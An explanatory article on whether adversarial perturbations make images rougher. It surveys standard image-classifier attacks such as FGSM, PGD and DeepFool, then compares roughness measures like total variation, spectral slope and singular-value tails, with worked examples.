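# Do adversarial perturbations make images rougher? Measuring image roughness to detect or explain adversarial examples

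## What are adversarial examples, and why would they be rough?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person sees little or no change. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. The standard example, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. The network labels the original "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical.

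The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it answer "ostrich". These changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They magnified the changes tenfold to make them visible in print, and the result looked much like fine-grained noise. Many people have since assumed that adversarial attacks work by adding such noise. If so, an attacked image is rougher than a natural one, meaning that it varies more between nearby pixels, and a program could detect it by measuring its roughness.

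### The perturbation and its budget

A clean image, x, is one that no attacker has altered. The perturbation, δ, is the pixel-by-pixel difference between an adversarial example and its clean original, so the adversarial example is x + δ. Attackers usually limit the size of the perturbation to a budget, ε. Croce and Hein (2020) give a formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier labels x correctly, an image z is adversarial at x when the classifier's top-scoring class for z is wrong, the distance from x to z is at most ε, and z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

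The distance is normally a p-norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where n is the number of pixel values. Three choices of p matter here:

- ℓ1 (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 (p = 2) is ordinary Euclidean distance. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows, and equals the largest change to any single value.

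A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. Shifting each by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget for images of that size, produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

None of these norms depends on where in the image the changes fall. Randomly shuffling the entries of δ leaves all three the same, even if it turns gentle shading into speckle. A budget therefore limits the size of a perturbation but barely constrains its roughness. If perturbations are rough, the cause must be the classifier or the way the attack searches.

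### Five attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss (its error score during training), which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. Computing the gradient requires full access to the network, a setting researchers call white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the classifier's answers.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set

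δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever direction raises the loss. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier with n weights of average magnitude m. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the score by εmn, so in a large image thousands of invisible nudges add up to a big swing. On GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label of their example photograph.

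Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget and take many small signed steps. After each step, they move any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. They also use PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against its current state.

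*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. For a linear two-class classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b, the shortest step to the decision boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖². DeepFool approximates a network by such a linear function at the current image, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on small images, and less than a tenth the size on the large photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

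Carlini and Wagner treat the same search as minimising the size of δ plus c times a penalty that falls to zero once the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. They find a suitable c by binary search. The attack has ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions, and a third that limits the number of altered pixels.

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that no manual tuning is needed. Croce and Hein built it from two self-adjusting versions of PGD, another white-box attack called FAB, and the black-box Square Attack. They tested it on more than 50 published models and, for nearly all of them, measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. It became the usual way to test defences. By 2022, a public leaderboard used it to rank over 120 of them, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

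*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by what they hold fixed. FGSM uses a distortion set in advance. DeepFool continues until it fools the classifier, however much distortion that takes, and Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest distortion that will fool it. Two adversarial versions of the same photograph can therefore have perturbations of very different sizes, and a roughness score that flags the FGSM version may well miss the DeepFool one.

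All five alter image files. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that physical attacks, such as stickers and patterned clothing, need changes strong enough for a camera to pick up. People can often see these changes.

### Spatial frequency, and what natural images are like

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance in an image. A photograph of clear sky is mostly low-frequency because it changes slowly from one side to the other, while a photograph of gravel has plenty of high-frequency content because it switches between light and dark every few pixels. The highest frequency a row of pixels can hold is a pattern that alternates at every pixel.

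The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of sine and cosine waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Nothing gets lost on the way. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, gives the example of a row of 18 pixels, which one can describe equally well by 18 brightness values or by the strengths of nine sines and nine cosines. The discrete cosine transform, on which JPEG compression relies, does the same job with cosines alone. For a row of N pixels x₀ to xₙ₋₁ (with n = N here), the strength of wave number k is

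g[k] = λₖ · Σⱼ xⱼ cos((2j + 1)kπ / 2N)

with λₖ a scaling constant. At k = 0 this is the average brightness, up to scale, and at k = N − 1 the wave changes sign at every pixel.

Squaring the strengths and plotting them against frequency gives the power spectrum. In natural images, power falls roughly as one over frequency squared. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces this finding to 1987 and explains it by describing a natural scene as a collage of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law. It calls the finding remarkably robust. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives an example: when the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced a set of greyscale photographs to pure black and white, the exponent's departure from 2 went only from 0.19 to 0.20.

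Under this law, a wave 32 times finer than another has about a thousandth of its power. Random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has, on average, equal power at every frequency. When faint noise of this kind is added to a photograph, it is negligible at low frequencies, but it may well exceed the photograph's own power at the highest ones. This is the best physical argument for looking for attacks in the high frequencies.

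The law describes an average, and individual images can differ from it considerably. Amplitude is the square root of power, so the law implies an amplitude slope of 1, but *Nature in motion* gives a typical range of 0.8 to 1.6. Over a 32-fold rise in frequency, the amplitude of an ordinary clean image could therefore fall by a factor of anywhere from 16 to 256. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) found an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies across patches of a landscape, from plain sky to tangled branches, but camera calibration, optical blur and later processing affected the high frequencies. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes the spectra of medical images as highly unnatural, so what counts as unusually rough depends on where the images come from.

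### Where the expectation came from

Several observations suggested that adversarial perturbations would be rough. Magnified perturbations look like noise. Zhang and colleagues built a magnifier that needs only the perturbed image, not the original, and it exposed noisy patterns from a range of popular attacks. It assumes only that natural images are locally smooth, which is reasonable because, as the textbook chapter *Spatial regularities* notes, the light at one point of a natural image is a good predictor of the light at another. People also tend to overlook faint fine detail, so we might expect an attacker who wants to stay hidden to put the changes there. Finally, blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG, both of which remove fine detail, undid some early attacks.

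In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argue that researchers wrongly concluded that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. On their account, researchers reasoned that perturbations invisible to people must be high-frequency, then thought the early success of two defences, blurring and JPEG compression, confirmed it. Maiya and colleagues call this a *post hoc* fallacy, and add that most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, while the same defences looked doubtful on larger images.

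Maiya and colleagues are right that a perturbation can be invisible without being rough. FGSM and PGD do not model human vision. They limit only the perturbation's norm, regardless of its frequency. Zhang and colleagues, who did find noisy patterns, remark that perturbations are often invisible only because their amplitude is so small. Faint, broad shading can be invisible too. Perturbations may still be rough for other reasons, and Maiya and colleagues found that whether they are rough varies with the dataset.

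### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Adversarial examples are rough" can mean at least four things:

- The perturbation claim: the perturbation, taken alone, is rough.
- The paired claim: an adversarial example is rougher than its own clean original.
- The population claim: adversarial examples as a group are rougher than clean images as a group.
- The causal claim: the added roughness is what makes the classifier err.

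A rough perturbation does not always make an image rougher, because it can cancel texture already there. If a row of pixels has values 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52, adding +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01 makes every pixel 0.51. The perturbation alternates at every pixel, which is as rough as a pattern can be, but the attacked row is flat. Although real photographs will rarely line up so neatly with an attack, the claim that an attacked image is rougher than its original still has to be tested by measuring both images.

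The paired claim also does not imply the population claim. Suppose clean photographs score from 2 to 60 on a roughness measure and an attack adds 3 to each. Every adversarial example is then rougher than its original, but an attacked picture of the sky, at 5, is far smoother than a clean picture of gravel. If attackers altered exactly the images in the clean group, the group average would rise by 3. If they favoured pictures of the sky, the attacked group could be smoother than the clean one. Even a rise of 3 in the average would be of little use to a detector, because clean scores already span 58 points and the detector receives one image at a time, without the original. A detector needs the population claim to hold strongly, with very little overlap between the two groups.

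Even if they did barely overlap, roughness could still be a by-product of the attack, useful for spotting it but irrelevant to why it works. Some of the oldest evidence on this comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who added random Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. Such noise is about as rough as an image gets. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it caused no errors in two small networks, while adversarial perturbations of average size 0.058 and 0.065 fooled the same networks on every image. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

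According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this is because random noise has no particular direction, so its effects on a classifier's score cancel on average, whereas the effects of an adversarial perturbation add up. Roughness alone is therefore not enough to fool a classifier, at least for these small digit networks from 2013. An explanation based on roughness would have to show that the rough part of an adversarial perturbation causes most of the change in the classifier's score, and this result leaves that question open. Even if the explanation is correct, detection could fail if the part that misleads the classifier is too faint to distinguish from ordinary differences between photographs.

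## How can the roughness of an image be measured?

Testing any of these claims requires a numerical measure of roughness, and at least ten exist. They give consistent results in extreme cases, such as speckle on a blank wall. On an ordinary photograph with a faint perturbation, two reasonable measures can give opposite results about whether the attack made the image rougher or smoother. The formulas below are for a single greyscale channel.

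### Total variation and squared-gradient energy

The simplest approach is to compare each pixel with its neighbours. Total variation (TV) adds up the sizes of the differences. Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A Principled Approach for Generating Adversarial Images under Non-Smooth Dissimilarity Metrics*, write it as

TV(v) = Σ ( |v[i+1, j] − v[i, j]| + |v[i, j+1] − v[i, j]| )

where v[i, j] is the pixel in row i and column j. For colour images they add up the channels. They point out that TV is a seminorm and not a true norm, because a uniform grey image is not zero but its TV is. A low score means that the image consists mostly of flat regions with few jumps between them.

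Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, use a slightly different formula for TV. They take the ℓp norm of the difference between each pair of adjacent rows, do the same for columns, and add the results. With p = 1 this is the formula above, but they set p = 2, which gives different numbers for the same picture. They clean attacked images by searching for a similar image with lower TV. This also alters textured parts of the photographs, because texture such as the weave of a jacket adds to TV just as a perturbation does.

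Squared-gradient energy squares the differences before adding them:

E(v) = Σ ( (v[i+1, j] − v[i, j])² + (v[i, j+1] − v[i, j])² )

Squaring gives one large jump more weight than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the brightness of a row of eight pixels rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If it rises in a single jump, TV is 0.60 and E is 0.36. If it rises in seven equal steps, TV is still 0.60 but E is only about 0.05. TV therefore gives a sharp edge and a blurred one the same score, while E depends heavily on how well focused the picture is. *Implicit Regularization Effects of the Sobolev Norms in Image Processing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a related contrast in image restoration. The classic Tikhonov method, which penalises squared differences, removes noise but smears the edges, whereas a TV penalty keeps the edges but tends to produce blocky steps.

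### An eight-pixel example

Take the row with the single jump,

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8

and add a perturbation that alternates between −0.03 and +0.03, starting with −0.03. The attacked row is

0.17, 0.23, 0.17, 0.23, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77, 0.83

The row now has six small differences of 0.06 where it had none, and the jump in the middle has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.54. TV rises from 0.60 to 0.90, because the small differences add 0.36 and the jump loses only 0.06. Squared-gradient energy falls from 0.36 to about 0.313, because the squares of the small differences add only 0.0216, while shrinking the jump removes 0.0684. The attack therefore made the row rougher as measured by TV but smoother as measured by squared-gradient energy.

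The sign of the perturbation matters too. If it starts with +0.03 instead, the jump grows to 0.66, TV rises to 1.02 and E rises to about 0.457. Writing D for the difference between neighbours, the general rule is

E(x + δ) = E(x) + E(δ) + 2 Σ Dx · Dδ

The last term is negative when the perturbation works against the image's edges and positive when it reinforces them. For a perturbation unrelated to the image, the term averages to zero, so E rises on average by E(δ), which is 0.0252 here. Attackers compute their perturbations from the image, so we can't assume the term averages to zero for adversarial perturbations.

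### Sorting the energy by frequency

Squared-gradient energy is also a weighted sum over the power spectrum. Zhu and colleagues give the general form, the squared Sobolev seminorm of order s:

∫ |ξ|²ˢ |f̂(ξ)|² dξ

where f̂(ξ) is the Fourier transform of the image at frequency ξ. At s = 0 every frequency counts equally, and the result is the ordinary squared ℓ2 norm. At s = 1 the weight grows with the square of the frequency, which gives the squared-gradient energy. Negative values of s favour the low frequencies instead.

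For a row of N pixels, the same relation holds exactly with the cosine strengths g[k] from the previous section, provided that λₖ is chosen to preserve total energy:

E = Σₖ 4 sin²(kπ / 2N) · g[k]²

The weight is close to 0 for the slowest waves and close to 4 for the finest. This explains the odd result in the eight-pixel example. Apart from its average brightness, the clean row consists of four waves (k = 1, 3, 5 and 7), each contributing exactly 0.09 to E. After the attack they contribute about 0.094, 0.078, 0.119 and 0.022. An edge contains some energy at the finest frequency, and the alternating perturbation cancelled part of it.

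High-frequency energy is simpler. It is the share of the squared coefficients that lies above a cutoff K:

HF = Σ(k ≥ K) g[k]² / Σₖ g[k]²

If we set K = 4 and exclude the average brightness, HF in the example falls from 7.8% to 6.7%. With the opposite sign, it rises to 10.5%. If we include the average brightness, the fall is from 2.1% to 1.8%, so two researchers can correctly report very different shares for the same image.

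The cutoff is also a choice. Maiya and colleagues divide the cosine frequencies into 64 bands, and call bands 0 to 32 low and bands 33 to 63 high. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three bands (low, middle and high) as part of a detector. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep* (2026) uses octave bands, each covering twice the frequency range of the one below.

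Even without an attack, small images look rougher than large ones when roughness is measured as the share of energy in the top half of an image's frequency range. If an image's power falls as one over frequency squared, every octave holds about the same energy, because higher octaves contain more waves, which offsets the lower power of each. The top half of the frequency range is always one octave. An image 224 pixels wide spans nearly seven octaves, so that half holds about 15% of the energy, excluding average brightness, compared with about 25% for an image 32 pixels wide, which spans only four.

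The spectral slope avoids a cutoff. One averages the power over all directions at each distance f from zero frequency, plots it on logarithmic axes, and fits a straight line:

log P(f) ≈ c − β log f

A smaller β means a flatter spectrum and a rougher image. Changing the contrast changes c but not β, which makes β convenient for comparing photographs. But a single line can miss a bump at the highest frequencies, where one would look for a faint, fine-grained perturbation. The averaging also discards direction, so an image with strong vertical stripes can have the same slope as one with texture in every direction.

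Spectral entropy, which Yang and colleagues also use, measures how evenly the energy is spread across frequencies. If pₖ is the share of energy at frequency k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Adding noise to a photograph usually raises the entropy. However, a pure checkerboard is as rough as any pattern can be, yet its entropy is zero because all of its energy is at one frequency.

### Wavelets

A Fourier wave covers the whole image, so a rough patch in one corner and faint roughness everywhere can produce similar spectra. Wavelets are short patterns that pick up detail at a particular place and scale. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, groups a row into pairs and computes an average and a difference for each. The finest-scale energy is

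W₁ = Σⱼ (x₂ⱼ₊₁ − x₂ⱼ)² / 2

Repeating the procedure on the averages gives W₂, W₃ and so on, for coarser and coarser detail.

In the eight-pixel example, a perturbation of either sign raises W₁ from 0 to 0.0072, which is the perturbation's entire energy. The edge contributes nothing because it falls between two pairs. Moving the edge by one pixel puts it inside a pair and raises W₁ for the clean row to 0.18, so the score depends on how the image lines up with the grid. Yang and colleagues use a related tool, Gabor filters, which are small wave patches at several frequencies and orientations, and record the average response.

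### What remains after smoothing

Another approach is to blur the image and measure what the blur removed. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, an attack that looks for smooth perturbations, penalise roughness in this way. For a perturbation r with Fourier transform R, and a low-pass filter H that keeps slow variation, their penalty is

Ω(r) = ∫ R(ω)² (1 − H(ω))² dω

or, computed on the pixels,

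Ω(r) = ‖r − r ∗ h‖₂²

where r ∗ h is the blurred perturbation. In their evaluation h is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. For an ideal filter of that width, Ω counts about 99% of the energy of a pattern that repeats every two pixels, 50% at four pixels, 7% at eight and less than 1% at sixteen. Blotches sixteen pixels across barely register, however strong they are. A wider filter would count them, but it would also count more of the ordinary shading if applied to a photograph.

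Instead of blurring, one can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, has long relied on this, since a hidden message disturbs the usual relation between a pixel and its surroundings. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, borrow one of the earliest such filters. It adds half of each of the four nearest neighbours and subtracts a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones. If x̂ᵢ is the prediction for pixel i, the score is

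p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), with 1/wᵢ proportional to 5 + σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the variance around the pixel. Where that variance is 95, a prediction error counts for a twentieth of what it would in a perfectly flat area. This is a sensible way to discount texture, which neighbours predict poorly even in clean images.

The filter's error is zero wherever the image varies in only one direction, so straight horizontal and vertical edges do not raise the score, but vertical stripes that alternate at every pixel do not raise it either. A checkerboard produces an error of four times its amplitude. The formula averages signed errors, which can cancel. With equal weights, the total would be close to zero for any image, apart from border effects, so the score depends on errors differing systematically between flat and textured areas.

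### Three smoothness measures from 2026

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, propose three smoothness scores for perturbations. Each score is negative or zero, and a higher score means a smoother perturbation. They write that, to their knowledge, no one had studied smoothness measures for adversarial attacks, although their first score is similar to the penalty of Dabouei and colleagues.

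The first two share a general formula. Let C_α be a smoothing operation whose strength is α. The score for an image or perturbation I is

T_C(I) = −∫₀^∞ e^(−α) |C_α(I) − I| dα

A smooth pattern changes little when smoothed, so its score stays near zero. Duhme and colleagues require that very strong smoothing turn the image into its average, and that the change grow with α. The factor e^(−α) keeps the strongest smoothing from dominating the score.

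For the Gaussian residual, C_α is a Gaussian blur with standard deviation α, where α takes integer values from 1 to 10. The exponential weights put 63% of the total weight on the one-pixel blur and 95% on the first three blurs. A one-pixel blur already removes most of a very fine pattern, so the score for such a pattern is fairly close to a plain one-pixel residual.

For the low-pass residual, C_α removes every frequency above a cutoff. α takes the same ten values, and the cutoff is proportional to (11 − α)², scaled to half the image size. This gives cutoffs of 100%, 81%, 64%, 49%, 36%, 25%, 16%, 9%, 4% and 1% of the highest frequency along a row. At 100% the filter removes almost nothing, so the step with the largest weight contributes little to the score. The 81% cutoff, which has the next largest weight, removes only the finest detail.

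The third measure is the first-order Taylor error. It treats the image as locally flat or evenly sloping, and tests how well that works. From each neighbouring pixel a, one extends a straight slope to the pixel x:

I_a(x) = I(a) + ⟨∇I(a), x − a⟩

One then averages these predictions over the four or eight neighbours to get I_approx, and compares the result with the real image:

T_∇(I) = −‖I_approx − I‖₂

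An even ramp scores zero, the smoothest possible value, although it has a positive TV. Curves, corners and speckle all lower the score.

Duhme and colleagues leave open how to compute the gradient ∇I, and the choice matters. Suppose we use central differences, which subtract the pixel on one side from the pixel on the other and halve the result. Along a row, the error at pixel 0 is then

½(I₋₁ + I₁) − ½I₀ − ¼(I₋₂ + I₂)

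This score is twice the amplitude for a pattern that alternates at every pixel, but exactly zero for one that repeats every four pixels, such as +, +, −, −. A perturbation made of these four-pixel stripes would count as perfectly smooth, so relying on this score alone would be unwise.

### Singular values and principal components

Singular values describe an image as a sum of simple layers. In each layer every row is a multiple of the same pattern, and the singular value s gives the layer's strength. The first few layers usually hold most of a photograph's energy, and many weak ones hold the rest. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, adds up the energy in the weak layers:

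ρ = Σ(i ≥ m) sᵢ²

The starting point m is the first layer whose singular value is at most 1% of the largest in 95% of the clean training images. It is chosen this way because a perturbation can change any singular value by at most the perturbation's own largest singular value. That change is negligible for strong layers but can be relatively large for weak ones.

Independent noise spreads over all the layers and raises ρ. However, ρ does not strictly measure roughness in the sense of variation between nearby pixels. Shuffling an image's rows can turn a smooth sky-to-ground gradient into jagged stripes, but it leaves every singular value, and therefore ρ, unchanged. Adding a checkerboard also makes a smooth image rougher, but a checkerboard is a single layer and may barely affect ρ. In a 32-by-32 image with an average brightness of 0.5, the largest singular value is at least 16, so the tail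 begins at about 0.16. A checkerboard of ±0.03 would hardly alter ρ because its singular value is 0.96, well above the tail.

Rotating an image by a quarter turn does not change ρ, but rotating it by, say, 45 degrees can. A vertical edge is one layer because all of its rows are identical, whereas a diagonal edge needs many layers. Kumar argues that rotating an image does not change ρ, but his proof is about matrix rotations, which mix rows with rows and columns with columns.

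Principal components are layers learned from a whole collection of images. The first component is the pattern that accounts for most of the variation between them, the second accounts for most of what remains, and so on. If eᵢ is the i-th component and μ the average image, the energy in the tail is

Σ(i ≥ m) ⟨x − μ, eᵢ⟩²

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the principal components that account for little variance. For photographs, these components tend to be fine-grained patterns, so measuring the weight on them is much like measuring high-frequency energy. But the training images determine what counts as unusual, so a detector using components learned from animal photographs may flag a clean X-ray as adversarial.

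### Statistics of neighbouring differences

All the measures so far reduce an image to one or a few numbers. Steganalysis also uses large tables of which pixel differences tend to follow one another. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies two sets of these tables to adversarial examples.

The smaller set, SPAM, starts with the difference between each pixel and the next, A[i, j] = X[i, j] − X[i, j+1]. It then estimates how likely each difference is, given the two before it:

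M(x, y, z) = P( A[i, j+2] = x | A[i, j+1] = y, A[i, j] = z )

It does the same in eight directions, then averages the horizontal and vertical tables into one table and the diagonal tables into another. Counting only differences from −3 to 3 grey levels gives 7³ = 343 entries per table, or 686 in all. The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model, predicts each pixel in 45 ways, rounds the errors, and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring errors occurs, which produces 34,671 numbers.

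These tables can register changes too small to change TV much. In a flat area, a difference of 0 always follows another 0. If a perturbation alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by one grey level, the differences become +2, −2, +2, −2, a sequence that smooth areas rarely produce. Larger changes can fall outside the SPAM table. An FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255 leaves neighbours in a flat area either equal or 16 levels apart, and the table has no entry for 16.

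The numbers don't form a scale from smooth to rough, so a classifier has to learn which combinations suggest an attack. It may instead learn signs of a particular attack or camera that have little to do with roughness.

### Fractal dimension and the Hölder exponent

Fractal dimension measures how quickly detail accumulates as one looks more closely. Treat a greyscale image as a landscape, with brightness as height, and cover it with boxes of side ε. If N(ε) is the number of boxes needed, the dimension is

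D = lim(ε → 0) log N(ε) / log(1/ε)

A smooth landscape has a dimension of 2, and an extremely jagged one approaches 3. The Hölder exponent describes the same property at a single point. It is the largest h, up to 1 for this simple version, for which

|I(x) − I(y)| ≤ C |x − y|ʰ

holds near the point for some constant C. A gentle slope has h = 1 and a sudden jump has h = 0.

*Fractal Characterization of Low-Correlation Signals in AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares images using box counting and two extensions: the multifractal spectrum, which describes how roughness varies between parts of an image, and lacunarity, which describes how unevenly the gaps in a texture are distributed. That work concerns AI-generated images, not adversarial ones. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, considers adversarial examples but discusses the fractal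 dimension of the set of all images in a class, not the roughness of one image. Very few or no published studies appear to have tested the multifractal spectrum or lacunarity as a roughness score for adversarial examples.

Both definitions may not work well on small images, because they describe what happens at ever finer scales and an image has no detail finer than a pixel. A 32-by-32 image allows box sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, which gives only five points for fitting a line. A faint perturbation mainly affects the one or two points for the smallest boxes.

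### Separating size from shape

Many of these scores grow with the size of the perturbation, even if its pattern stays the same. Doubling every value of δ doubles its TV and the absolute values of all three of Duhme and colleagues' scores, and quadruples E and Ω. Kumar notes that the change in ρ is on the order of ε², and his test failed to identify FGSM images at ε = 0.0001. The scores also depend on the units, since storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies TV by 255 and E by 65,025.

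A weak attack is easy to mistake for a smooth one. If a DeepFool perturbation had the same pattern as an FGSM one but a tenth of the size, it would have a tenth of the TV and a hundredth of the squared-gradient energy.

Dabouei and colleagues recognised the problem and added a second score, Ω / ‖r‖₂², which is the share of the perturbation's energy that the blur removes. Their results on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, show how much this can change:

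| Attack | Ω | Ω / ‖r‖₂² |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.111 | 0.871 |
| Colour shift (random changes of hue and saturation) | 0.104 | 0.238 |
| Gradient attack with a roughness penalty | 0.089 | 0.358 |
| SmoothFool | 0.029 | 0.051 |

DeepFool and the colour shift have about the same raw roughness score, but after normalisation DeepFool's score is nearly four times as high. Normalisation also reverses the order of the colour shift and the penalised gradient attack, as it does on four of the five ImageNet networks tested. With this blur, independent random noise would have a normalised score of about 0.76.

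Dividing squared-gradient energy by ‖δ‖₂² makes a similar correction. For a two-dimensional perturbation δ, the ratio E(δ) / ‖δ‖₂² ranges from 0 for a uniform shift to nearly 8 for a checkerboard, and is about 4 for independent noise. High-frequency energy, spectral slope and spectral entropy need no correction when applied to δ, because multiplying δ by a constant does not change them.

Duhme and colleagues instead choose each budget so that the attack lowers a model's accuracy to a third of its clean value, which matches the attacks by effect but not by size. They later rescale their curves to run from 0 to 1, but don't describe rescaling the perturbations themselves. To cause the same drop in accuracy, an attack that limits the ℓ2 norm should need a smaller ℓ2 norm than one that limits the ℓ1 norm. The Taylor score is an ℓ2 norm, so the first attack could score as smoother even if its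 pattern were just as rough. This may partly explain their finding that perturbations get smoother as p rises from 1 to 2.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares the amplitudes of clean and attacked images by their percentage difference at each frequency, because the amplitudes of natural images fall steeply as frequency rises. This helps show where a perturbation is large relative to the image, but dividing by the clean image's amplitudes makes even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency appear concentrated at high frequencies.

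Normalising by size suits the perturbation claim, which concerns only the pattern of δ. For the paired claim, the measure has to include the size of δ, because a stronger version of the same rough pattern may well make the image rougher. Attacks can then be compared fairly only if they have equal budgets in the same norm. For the population claim, differences in contrast, resolution and compression between the clean images can affect measured roughness as much as the attack does.

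The table lists what affects each measure, based on the definitions rather than on experiments. "Resolution" means smoothly enlarging an image to twice its width and height. JPEG compression treats each block of 8 by 8 pixels separately, which can leave small jumps at the block borders.

| Measure | Edges | Texture | Fine noise | Resolution | JPEG history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Sharp and blurred edges count alike | Raises it | Usually raises it | Score per pixel roughly halves | Lower inside blocks, higher at borders |
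| Squared-gradient energy | Sharp edges dominate | High contrast raises it most | Usually raises it, but can cancel part of an edge | Score per pixel falls to about a quarter | Lower inside blocks, higher at borders |
| High-frequency energy | Sharp edges raise it | Fine texture raises it, coarse texture lowers it | Usually raises it | Falls | Usually falls |
| Spectral slope (β) | Blurring steepens it | Fine texture flattens it | Flattens the high end | Steepens the high end | Usually steepens the high end |
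| Finest wavelet energy | Depends on position | Fine texture raises it | Raises it | Falls as detail moves to coarser bands | Usually falls |
| Gaussian or low-pass residual | Sharp edges raise it | Counts if finer than the filter | Raises it | Falls per pixel unless the filter grows too | Usually falls |
| Taylor error (before the minus sign) | Even ramps score zero, sharp edges do not | Raises it, except some four-pixel patterns | Raises it | Falls per pixel | Lower inside blocks, higher at borders |
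| Singular-value tail | Diagonal and curved edges raise it | Irregular texture raises it | Raises it | Needs a new starting point m | Usually falls |
| Principal-component tail | Depends on the training images | High if unlike the training images | Raises it | Needs images of the training size | Shifts if compression differs from training |
| Neighbouring differences | Large jumps fall outside the SPAM table | Changes many entries | One grey level can be enough | Changes many entries | Changes many entries |
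| Fractal dimension | Depends on the range of box sizes | Irregular texture raises it | Raises it at the smallest scales | Lowers it at the smallest scales | Can lower it at the smallest scales |

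## Is an attacked image rougher than its own original?

Most added perturbations probably make an image rougher than its original, because a perturbation unrelated to the image's detail almost always adds roughness. The exceptions are perturbations that counteract that detail.

### When a perturbation can smooth an image

The squared-gradient energy of an attacked image is, as before, E(x) + E(δ) + 2 Σ Dx · Dδ, and only the last part, the cross term, can bring the total below E(x). Regrouping its sum by pixel shows when it is negative:

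Σ Dx · Dδ = Σᵢ δᵢ Lᵢ, where Lᵢ = Σ(j next to i) (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Lᵢ is positive where a pixel is brighter than its neighbours and negative where it is darker. The cross term is therefore negative when the perturbation tends to darken the brighter pixels and brighten the darker ones, as a mild blur does, and positive when it tends to do the opposite, as sharpening does.

For the image to become smoother overall, the cross term also has to outweigh E(δ). If ρ is the correlation between Dx and Dδ (the cosine of the angle between them), this happens when

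ρ < −½ √( E(δ) / E(x) )

A faint perturbation can make an image smoother if its differences between neighbouring pixels are even weakly negatively correlated with the image's own. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a greyscale photograph differ by 0.1 (root mean square), and the perturbation moves each pixel up or down by 1/255. If neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions about half the time, a correlation of −0.03 is enough to make the photograph smoother. At 8/255 it takes about −0.22. Random noise would hardly ever reach −0.03, because on an image of 224 by 224 pixels its chance correlations have a standard deviation of at most about 0.006. An attack that follows the classifier's gradient might reach it, but we can't determine from algebra whether it does.

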